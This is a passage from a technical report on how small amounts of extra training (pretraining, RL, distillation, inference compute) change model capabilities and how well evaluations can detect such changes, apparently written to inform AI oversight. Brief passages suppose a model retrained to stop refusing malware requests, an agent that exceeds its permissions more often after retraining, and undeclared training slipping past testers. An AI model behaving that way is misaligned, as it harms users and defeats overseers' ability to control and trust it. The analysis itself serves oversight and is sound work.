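The published index uses different units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 index points. A tenfold increase in compute raises capability by 0.168 × 2.303 = 0.39 units, or about 9 index points. (Using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead would give about 11.)

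METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues also relate capability to this measure. They find that the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C). With the average k, the horizon is therefore proportional to compute raised to the power 0.62. The ranges below use the lowest and highest of the three values of k.

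| Training compute | Gain in index points | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 0.04 (0.03–0.05) | 0.6% longer (0.4–0.7%) |
| 10% more | 0.4 (0.3–0.5) | 6% longer (4–7%) |
| 2 times | 2.8 (2.0–3.3) | 1.5 times as long (1.4–1.7) |
| 10 times | 9 (7–11) | 4 times as long (3–5) |

By this estimate, a 10% increment raises the index by about as much as the frontier rises in ten days. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. This gain is also much smaller than the uncertainty in a model's score. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1 is almost 3 points wide.

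A tenfold increase in training compute, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, lowers the loss by only 0.03 to 0.04 but adds 9 index points, nearly half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A fall in loss that looks negligible can therefore mean a considerable gain in capability. A 10% increment adds little capability mainly because it is a small part of a tenfold increase.

The table relies on two extrapolations. The compute slope comes from 12 models whose sizes differ by large factors, and applying it to a 1% change assumes no abrupt changes between those sizes. The link between capability and time horizon comes from a wider set of models, including ones with extensive reasoning training, so it may not apply to a model that has only had more pretraining. The conversion above also applies to an earlier version of the index, which Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according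 to the list of publications in its *Our latest work*.

### Do some abilities appear suddenly?

Averages and slopes don't help predict an ability that appears all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On several tests, models scored no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, and then scores rose sharply.

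Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a test requires a ten-token answer and gives no credit unless all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it passes with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A chart of pass rates looks flat and then turns steeply upwards, but a score that gives credit for each correct token would show steady improvement.

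Later results support much of this reply. Held and colleagues found that the predictability of MMLU, which other researchers had described as unpredictable, depends heavily on the format of the questions. Scale explained only 28% of the variance in loss when models had to pick a letter, but 61% when the researchers measured the probability of each answer's full text along with its letter. The best accuracy hardly changed (81.3% with the full text instead of 82.0%). An apparent jump can also come from having too few models to compare, since a typical family has only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues put models from many families on one scale and found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve, which they could predict from models weaker than Llama 2 7B.

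Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) defended a version of emergence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size and found that performance on some tests stays at chance until the loss falls below a particular value, even when the score gives partial credit. Loss is therefore a better predictor than parameter count of when an ability will appear, but performance on these tests still doesn't improve steadily as loss falls. OpenAI's November 2026 essay on perplexity similarly links new capabilities to particular losses.

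The dispute is mostly about whether someone can predict an ability from smaller models. The effect of a small increment depends on how steeply the ability climbs with compute, and even a smooth S-curve can be very steep. For 1% more compute to add 10 points to a score, the score would have to climb from 10% to 90% while compute rose by only about 12%. Comparing finished models can't rule out such a steep climb, because neighbouring models in a family usually differ in compute by far more than 12%.

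Bhagia and colleagues saved checkpoints at intervals of less than 3% of each run and used about 1,400 of them to fit their accuracy curves. On all eight tests, the points lay close to a shared S-curve, with an average error between 0.4% and 2.6%. This is fairly good evidence against very abrupt jumps on those tests. But they had averaged neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise, which would also blur a jump, and had left out two tests with noisier results. All the tests were multiple-choice, and they scored models by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. They note that models can't handle questions with lettered options until they have several billion parameters, although scoring the full answers shows steady progress in much smaller models.

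### How small errors add up over long tasks

Many real tasks give no partial credit, even though partial credit may be the better way to study how a model learns. A program with one serious mistake may not run, and an attacker who fails at one stage of a break-in may gain nothing. For such tasks, the steep curve from all-or-nothing scoring describes the results a user gets.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this the basis of an argument that scaling pays off better than the loss suggests. Assume a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, that p is the same for every step, that the steps are independent, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

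H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 99% and s = 50%, H is about 69 steps. Raising p to 99.5% increases H to about 138. An improvement of half a percentage point might look like noise on a test of single steps, but here it doubles the length of task the model completes half the time.

Raising per-step accuracy another quarter of a point, to 99.75%, doubles the horizon again to 277 steps, and the next doubling takes only an eighth of a point. Per-step accuracy can therefore improve by ever smaller amounts while the horizon grows exponentially. The effect requires a model that is already reliable, since going from 80% to 80.5% lengthens the horizon only from 3.1 steps to 3.2.

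The numbers are less dramatic when expressed as error rates. Let ε = 1 − p. When ε is small, ln(p) is approximately −ε, so the horizon for a 50% success rate is about 0.69/ε. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy halves the error rate and so doubles the horizon. The half-point gain looks small only because accuracy can't go above 100%. Under these assumptions, a small proportional reduction in errors produces a similarly small proportional increase in horizon, so cutting the error rate by 1% lengthens the horizon by about 1%.

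The same algebra limits how much a small increment can raise the success rate on a task of fixed length. The probability of completing L steps is about e^(−εL). A small proportional cut in ε raises this probability most when εL = 1, where each 1% cut adds about 0.37 percentage points. So if 10% more compute reduces errors by 2%, it adds at most about 0.7 points, however long the task is.

### Testing the independence assumption

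Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and then test models on a task that consists only of repeated steps. They give the model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. They test Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and tell them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

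All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. If they had stayed at 99% accuracy per step, their success rate would not have fallen below half until turn 69. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below half within 15 turns. A constant per-step accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. So accuracy declines as the task goes on, and a single-step test greatly overstates how long these models can keep going.

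To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that the model has trouble with long inputs. Accuracy was lower still when the history contained more errors. They use the term "self-conditioning" for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Increasing model size did not reduce this effect.

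These two departures from independence affect the horizon differently. Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, because they count a run as successful only if it contains no mistakes, and such a run has no earlier errors for the model to condition on. Self-conditioning does matter for tasks where a model could otherwise recover from a mistake, because the mistake makes recovery harder.

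An error rate that rises during a task shortens the horizon and also reduces the benefit of improvement. Suppose the chance of error at each step is proportional to the step's number, so that step 20 is twice as risky as step 10. The expected number of errors then grows with the square of the task's length, and halving every error rate lengthens the horizon by about 41% (a factor of √2) instead of doubling it. Bottlenecks also reduce the benefit. If a model always fails at one step, doing the others more reliably doesn't help it complete the task.

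The ability to recover from errors has the opposite effect. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the horizon is about 690 steps. If the model learns to repair 95%, the horizon doubles to nearly 1,400 steps, even though it still makes an error in 1% of steps.

### Which increments could double the horizon?

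Under the simple formula, doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate per step. If that rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, halving it would take 49 to 88 times as much compute under the Chinchilla law, and 10% more compute would lengthen a 69-step horizon by about one step. The relation from Ho and colleagues, by contrast, implies that about three times as much compute doubles the horizon (2.6 to 4.8 times, depending on k). Epoch AI similarly notes that, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. With the relation from Ho and colleagues, 10% more compute lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 73. Under the independence assumption, this raises the success rate on a task of any given length by at most about 2 percentage points.

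Sinha and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this. Larger models kept going for considerably longer, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off, but the largest Qwen3 model had eight times as many parameters as the smallest. Because they had at most four sizes per family, the researchers declined to fit a scaling law. Their results give good reason to doubt that large increases in compute are wasted, but they aren't evidence that an extra 1% of ordinary pretraining matters.

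Reasoning had a much greater effect. Without writing out intermediate steps, DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions in a single turn. R1, a version of the same model trained to reason before answering, did over 100. GPT-5, also reasoning, did more than 2,100, and the next best model in that 2025 comparison did 432. Models trained to reason also did not show the self-conditioning effect. These gains came from post-training and extra computation when answering, so an estimate based on pretraining loss would miss them.

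More narrowly targeted training could also work if errors are concentrated. Suppose half of a model's mistakes in long software tasks come from misreading one kind of error message. Training that removed this habit would halve the error rate and double the horizon, even if it improved nothing else. The average loss would barely change. If one token in a hundred decides whether a step succeeds, and the model's probability of getting that token right rises from 99% to 99.5%, the loss averaged over all tokens falls by about 0.00005. That is a quarter of the reduction from 1% more pretraining at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary pretraining improves the model slightly on everything it reads, but a developer who knows which mistakes matter can direct the same compute at those tokens alone.

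## When does a small amount of training change a model a lot?

A small amount of training can change a model much more than the same amount of ordinary pretraining if it uses, for example, a different learning rate, training signal, choice of data or source of answers for the model to imitate.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring such changes by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Most of the techniques the paper surveyed, such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it better and picking the best of several answers, had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

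If fine-tuning uses the usual 1% of the original compute and has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, matching it with more pretraining would take a fivefold increase in compute, or about 162 successive 1% increases (ln(5)/ln(1.01)). On the slope that Ho and colleagues estimated, a fivefold increase adds 6.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a 1% increase adds 0.04.

The unit has weaknesses. Each gain applies to one benchmark, so a technique that gives a fivefold gain in mathematics may do nothing for biology, and the gains from two techniques don't necessarily multiply. The survey also ran no experiments and predates reasoning models.

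### The last stretch of pretraining

While the learning rate is high, each adjustment overshoots a little, and the parameters jitter around good values without settling on them. In a simplified case with a bowl-shaped loss and random noise in every adjustment, the extra loss from jitter is proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate to a tenth removes nine-tenths of it. This can happen quickly because the model has already learned most of what it needs, and its parameters only have to settle.

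Many developers also switch to better or harder data near the end. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats this as a separate stage called mid-training. In its experiments, pretraining used problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. Mid-training used 80% of its budget for problems with 11 to 14 operations and the rest for the earlier problems, so that the model would not forget how to solve them.

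The final phase of pretraining, when the learning rate is lowered, can be short. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained a model with a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. At each of 14 points along the run, they produced a usable checkpoint by lowering the learning rate over 5 billion tokens, which is about 2.5% of the training for the longest run.

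Suppose, as an invented example, that a checkpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP has a loss 0.02 higher than the refitted Chinchilla law predicts for a finished run of that size. Its loss would match that of a finished run with about a third of the compute. If a final phase of 2.5% more training brought the loss down to the law's prediction, the compute-equivalent gain would be about three. This is consistent, at least in direction, with the late fall in loss that Hoffmann and colleagues saw in their runs.

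A developer can get this gain only once per run, because it comes from compute already used, and a finished model has little of it left. The danger is that an overseer will judge an unfinished checkpoint and then allow a few per cent more training, assuming that little will change.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The training program compares each solution's reward with the group's average, then makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

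A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time produces a mixed group in only 1.6% of cases. At a success rate of 1% the figure is 15%, and at 10% it is 81%. Near the top it falls again, back to 15% for a model that succeeds 99% of the time. This is one reason to expect slow progress at first, then fast progress, then slow progress again. Khatri and colleagues fit exactly such an S-curve to the success rate on held-out problems:

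success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness.

For ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, the scaling exponent B is about 2, so the model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain as RL compute rises ninefold. At the midpoint, 10% more RL compute adds nearly 5% of the total gain, but at 90% of the gain, the same relative increase adds less than 2%.

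A ninefold increase in RL compute can still be a small part of the whole training run. Khatri and colleagues note that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If that run had ended at 90% of the total possible gain on a curve with B = 2, the final ninefold increase would have produced four-fifths of that gain and used about 3.3% as much compute as pretraining.

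A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely matched the results up to 100,000. But the ceiling depends on details of the method. In one setup, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The same fix made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the full ScaleRL recipe.

### Poor scaling from a small base

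Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, was more pessimistic. He read the slopes off OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, 100 times as much RL raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. He connects this to how little information RL provides. In pretraining the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the answer was right.

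Ord also explains that developers still found RL worth scaling up because they began with so little of it that they could multiply it many times while barely raising total training compute. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 16.5 points on AIME, based on Ord's reading of the o1 chart.

| RL so far, as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute from 10 times as much RL | AIME gain from 1% more total compute, all spent on RL |
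|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 17 points |
| 1% | 9% | 5 points |
| 10% | 82% | 0.7 points |
| 100% | 450% | 0.1 points |

A 1% increment is therefore important for a model that has had almost no RL, and trivial for one that has had as much RL as pretraining. (The first row is probably too generous, because an S-curve is flat at the very beginning.)

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, and he had few data points. Better methods also steepen the curve, and ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of a common older method. These are good reasons to doubt the factor of 10,000, but they matter less for the pattern in the table, which comes from RL's small initial share of compute. A steeper slope would make the early increments even more valuable.

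Ord's straight line and the S-curve from Khatri and colleagues differ mainly at high compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs and then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The run with only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with both mathematics and coding levelled off, as the S-curve predicts. The two fits were often almost identical over the first 200 steps, so early results may not show when the returns will run out.

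How much RL improves a model also depends on its pretraining. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess games and then on chess puzzles, which made it practical to vary both stages. Within the range they studied, each tenfold increase in RL added a constant amount to the success rate, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more data. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.99 at the highest RL compute. The researchers found a similar pattern in their mathematics model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* likewise reports that lowering the pretraining loss of Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, improved its performance after RL.

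### How much RL do developers already use?

According to a law fitted by Shen and colleagues, the best share of compute for RL is about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. It is unclear whether the share keeps rising. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, pretraining always receives the largest share, and the best share for RL rises with the budget and then falls.

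Developers seldom publish how they actually divide compute between pretraining and RL. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small beside pretraining. A month later, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 that Ord read as showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this balance but had not reached it.

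The clearest figures from 2026 are Cursor's own claims about models it builds on other developers' base models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor used 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, and that post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor says additional training and RL made up 85% of the compute. That figure includes further pretraining on code, so it doesn't give the share for RL alone. A company that starts from someone else's base model may also divide its compute differently from one that pretrains its own.

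If these figures are typical, RL in mathematics and coding is largely past the rows of the table where a small amount of training produces a large change. But a model with a lot of RL on code may have had almost none on, say, laboratory planning, and training there could start near the bottom of a new S-curve. Epoch AI believes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into extending RL to new domains. An overseer would therefore need to know how much RL a model has had in the relevant domain, as well as in total.

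### Fine-tuning on a narrow skill

Fine-tuning on a single subject can take very little compute. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 8,192 solutions per step and at most 16,384 tokens per solution. The Qwen run took at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, if we count two operations per parameter to write each token and six to train on it.

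Both models improved at mathematics. The Qwen model also improved on a puzzle task called BoxNet, although its RL had used only mathematics problems. Its success rate on a single BoxNet attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

A model can improve a lot from a small amount of training if it can already use a good method but rarely does. On one programming question, the base model's 16 answers used three strategies, including binary search. After RL, all 16 answers used binary search. Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

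Cheng and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model of this process, in which RL eventually removes the strategies that the training problems don't favour and preserves the relative frequencies of the rest. Suppose a language model uses a poor strategy 90% of the time and two good ones 8% and 2% of the time. After training removes the poor one, the others rise to 80% and 20%. The language model uses each good strategy ten times as often without having learned a new one. Real training may also add new strategies, since 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Some of these strategies may have been too rare to show up in so few attempts.

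Removing strategies can also harm performance on tasks that need them. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same training data improved one of the Qwen and Gemma models and made the other worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 in mathematics reversed the effect on how many programming contest problems the Qwen model could solve given many attempts. So the amount of training isn't enough to predict even whether performance on another task will go up or down.

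Specialising a model can take a lot of compute. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents, but Cursor says most of the model's compute went into training after the base model.

### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also train a model on answers written by a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. The stronger model, or teacher, may have needed a lot of training and many attempts to produce a good solution. The model being trained, or student, only has to imitate that solution, and it gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. The student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

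Cheng and colleagues trained the same two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. Assuming the solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, training the Qwen student took about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single A100 at full speed could do in under two days. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the Qwen student beat the models trained with RL, but it got worse in many other areas. The Gemma student got worse at everything tested outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each student already resembled the teacher.

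Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models seem brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, however they are distilled. Distillation produces a large improvement only when the teacher is much better than the student, so it helps a developer catch up more readily than it helps the leader advance.

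The leader could still use its own model as a teacher by giving it more time to think. It would train the model to produce the resulting answers without the extra time, then repeat the process with the improved model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that the cost of generating such training data is falling quickly. Its data don't show whether companies are running this loop successfully.

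### Compute spent when the model answers

Using more compute at inference can improve a model's answers without any training. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose the best. In the o1 charts, Ord found that 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%.

Training determines how well a model uses extra reasoning time. Ord estimates that RL for the first reasoning models increased total training compute by only about 1%. The models did somewhat better with answers of the same length, but they gained much more from being able to reason productively for about 30 times as long. A test that cuts answers short would therefore miss most of the improvement from that training.

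Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much inference compute can replace training compute. He did this work in a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed treaty limits on training, but his conclusions are his own. He compared the best-scoring models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. He estimates that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of about 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Both factors fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100. The factor in compute may be smaller than the factor in tokens, because models trained with less compute are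 often smaller and need fewer operations per token.

A weaker model can't always catch up by thinking for longer. In every half-year period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. These limits vary by task. He compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same date. The larger model had nine times the training compute. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test.

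On several tests, newer models can use more tokens before their scores plateau. The exchange rate comes from comparing models that may differ in training methods as well as compute.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Their exact training compute is not public, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

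Epoch AI uses rough costs to illustrate how this could happen. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same overall performance. Total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, with no change in post-training spending, because the new methods have a compute-equivalent gain of about ten. Epoch AI warns that this factor rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

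SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model. If so, all the improvement between them came from further training of that model and from longer reasoning.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, post-training data and compute for the necessary experiments. OpenAI was also short of chips for a much larger pretraining run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months.

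The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Finding a better method can take far more compute than using it. An overseer who counts only the final run will miss the compute used for that research, and a second developer who learns the method may not have to repeat the research.

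Epoch AI did not expect the reduction in training compute to last. Once post-training takes up much of the total compute, tripling it nearly triples the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers can partly separate a model's abilities from its habits by giving it many attempts at each problem. Cheng and colleagues compared success on a single attempt with success at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL usually made models more likely to succeed on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems they could solve within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. BoxNet was an exception, where the Qwen model's success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

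Researchers can measure the effect of training more closely in chess, because they can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mainly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also made wrong moves more likely. RL therefore greatly changed how the models usually played, and in some cases it let them find solutions they had been very unlikely to find before.

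The same distinction applies to safety. Suppose a model knows how to write working malware but refuses 99% of requests for it. To make it comply, a developer only has to change which of two familiar responses it gives, without teaching it any programming. Even before this training, a user who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting malware at least once, if the attempts were independent.

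An AI agent's habits matter much more when it acts without supervision, because nobody selects the best of many attempts. If retraining makes an agent exceed its permissions once in ten tasks instead of once in 10,000, the expected number of violations over 1,000 tasks rises from 0.1 to 100, though the agent may score the same on every test of ability. Scaling laws for loss set no minimum on the training needed for such a change, because they describe how quickly a model learns to predict its data, not how quickly it can switch between things it already knows how to do.

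## Can tests detect a small improvement, and how often should they be run?

A tester who scores a model before and after extra training must decide whether the difference in scores comes from the training or from chance. The answer depends mainly on how large the difference is and how many questions the test contains.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole set. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

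SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the 95% interval extends 7 points either way.

If two checkpoints answer separate samples of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.0 points. A tester can reduce this error by giving both checkpoints the same questions and comparing their answers question by question, which statisticians call paired analysis. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, then add no noise. If the checkpoints disagree on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). If they disagree on a tenth of 198 questions, it is 2.2 points.

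### How many questions it takes to detect one point

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly accept a false alarm 5% of the time and ask for 80% power. An observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For it to do so four times out of five, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors, and the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ is

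n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ² ≈ 7.85 · V/δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. For two models near 50% accuracy with independent samples, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 39,000 questions per model. If both models answer the same questions and disagree on a tenth of them, V is about 0.1 and the number falls to about 7,900.

Halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. By Epoch AI's trend, 10% more pretraining adds about half a point on GPQA Diamond, which would take roughly 31,000 questions to detect even with pairing. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the smallest gain a paired comparison can detect is 6.3 points. On the same trend, a gain that large would take more than three times as much training compute.

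These numbers apply near the middle of a test's range. On an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100%, the number of questions needed to detect a given small fall in loss is proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)), where s is the score. Chance variation shrinks towards the top of the range, but the gain in score shrinks faster, so testing a model that scores 95% takes about five times as many questions as testing one that scores 50%.

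A finding of "no significant difference" can also mislead an overseer. If two checkpoints get exactly the same score on GPQA Diamond in the paired comparison above, the 95% interval still allows a gain of 4.4 points, equivalent to more than doubling the compute. Showing that a model has not improved requires an equivalence test, in which the tester decides in advance how large a change would be acceptable, then checks that the whole interval lies inside that bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds is a false alarm.

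### What repeated answers can and cannot fix

Two checkpoints may disagree on more than the assumed tenth of the questions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. If the chance of success varies evenly across the questions from 0% to 100%, a model run twice will get a third of them right on one run and wrong on the other. Detecting a one-point gain between two nearly identical checkpoints would then take about 26,000 questions.

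Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes much of this randomness. Miller works through a case with 198 questions in which the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. (The paper gives 13.2 and 7.5. Correcting a small slip in its variance calculation gives 12.9 and 6.8.)

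Collecting more answers to each question eventually stops helping, because training doesn't affect every question equally. Suppose the true change in accuracy varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, so some questions get easier for the model and others get harder. With 198 questions, a tester could not reliably detect an average gain below 2 points, however many times the models answered each one.

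Compute rarely limits testing. Suppose a model with 310 billion parameters, the compute-optimal size at 10²⁵ FLOP, writes 10,000 tokens for each of 39,000 questions. That takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.002% of its training compute. Good questions are scarcer, because experts have to write and check them and developers have to keep them out of the training data.

Large tests can also contain less information than their size suggests. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error on DROP three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. The true detection limit is then 1.7 to 2.5 times higher than those figures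 imply.

Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. An overseer who doesn't know what a developer trained for might test 20 separate abilities. If the tests are independent and each uses a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Using a 0.25% level for each test brings this back to about 5%, but nearly doubles the number of questions each test needs. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not significant after a correction of this kind.

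### Noise from the training run

A model's score also fluctuates during training for reasons that have little to do with progress. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to measure this, trained ten models with different random seeds on 210 billion tokens each and used the standard deviation of their final scores as a measure of noise. It also measured how consistently the scores rose from one checkpoint to the next.

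Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter models. Ten differed in their random starting parameters and ten in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore estimate the noise from one run's final checkpoints, without training the model repeatedly.

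On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of a billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.4 points, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of about 0.6. A one-point gain from one checkpoint to another would then be weak evidence that the model had improved. Adding questions reduces this noise only partly, because some fluctuations affect many questions at once.

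Heineman and colleagues found that averaging the results of several checkpoints makes small improvements easier to detect. It also helps to score the probability the model gives to the right answer, a measure closely related to loss, instead of counting right answers.

Whether these fluctuations count as noise depends on what the overseer wants to know. They make it harder to infer whether a developer did some undeclared training. But someone deciding whether to allow the release of a particular checkpoint cares about that checkpoint's abilities, including any it gained by luck.

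### Long tasks and rare failures

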